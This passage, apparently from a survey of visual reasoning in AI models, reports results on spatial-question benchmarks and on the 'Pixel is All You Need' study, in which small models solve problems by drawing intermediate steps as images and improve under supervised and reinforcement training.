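But strong models sometimes read spatial relations well. On questions about real scenes in *FlowBench* (2026), such as which object is closer or further left, GPT-6 Astra was right 94.2 per cent of the time and people 87.2 per cent, though the model and the people answered different subsets of the questions. The model was given only images, without separate 3D data. In simulated scenes, people did better than every model that had no additional training.

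These tests show that models that handle the equivalent reasoning in text well still often misread pictures. They don't measure a representation gap, because none of them poses the same question as both a picture and a description.

### Learning to reason in pixels

In *Pixel is All You Need*, Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue against always converting a picture to text before reasoning starts. They first gave existing image generators a picture of a card with a printed question and an empty answer box. Most of the systems that they could test without outside help left the box empty or filled it in wrongly. Qwen-Image-2.1, for example, scored 0 per cent by itself and 86 per cent when a language model rewrote its instructions, often adding the answer. When the researchers deleted only the answer from the rewritten instructions, the score went back to 0.

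Chu and colleagues then trained their own models from random weights, without any text input. Each model receives a picture of the problem and produces a new picture with one more step written or drawn in. It repeats this on its own output until it has filled in the answer. The models have between 7.6 and 458 million parameters, far fewer than a current language model.

Drawing step by step greatly improved accuracy. In one task, the model does a calculation and then paints the region that the result refers to. A model with 130 million parameters solved 98.1 per cent of new problems when it drew the steps and 29.2 per cent when it had to produce the answer at once. In another task, the model follows crossing curves and adds up the numbers along one of them. It solved 49.2 per cent with the steps and 17.0 per cent without them. The text maps in Wong and colleagues' study probably helped for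 a similar reason, since both methods make the model record intermediate results for use in the next step.

Reinforcement learning, with a reward based only on whether the answer in the picture was right, improved the models further. On word problems, accuracy rose from 23.7 to 84.6 per cent, while further training on worked examples with the same amount of computation reached at most 39.0. The gain over the best supervised training is probably smaller than this gap, because another model of the same size reached 78.6 per cent from worked examples alone.

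Unlike the pixel agents in earlier sections, these models first learned from correct intermediate pictures, so they could already read the problem and carry out the steps when training with the reward began. A pixel agent that starts from random weights has to learn all of this from the reward. The pictures are also very regular, with text in one fixed font on a plain grey background, and the new problems look like the training problems. Chu and colleagues show that a network can read, calculate and compare entirely in pixels when it gets suitable training, but they didn't test whether it still can when the pictures look different.
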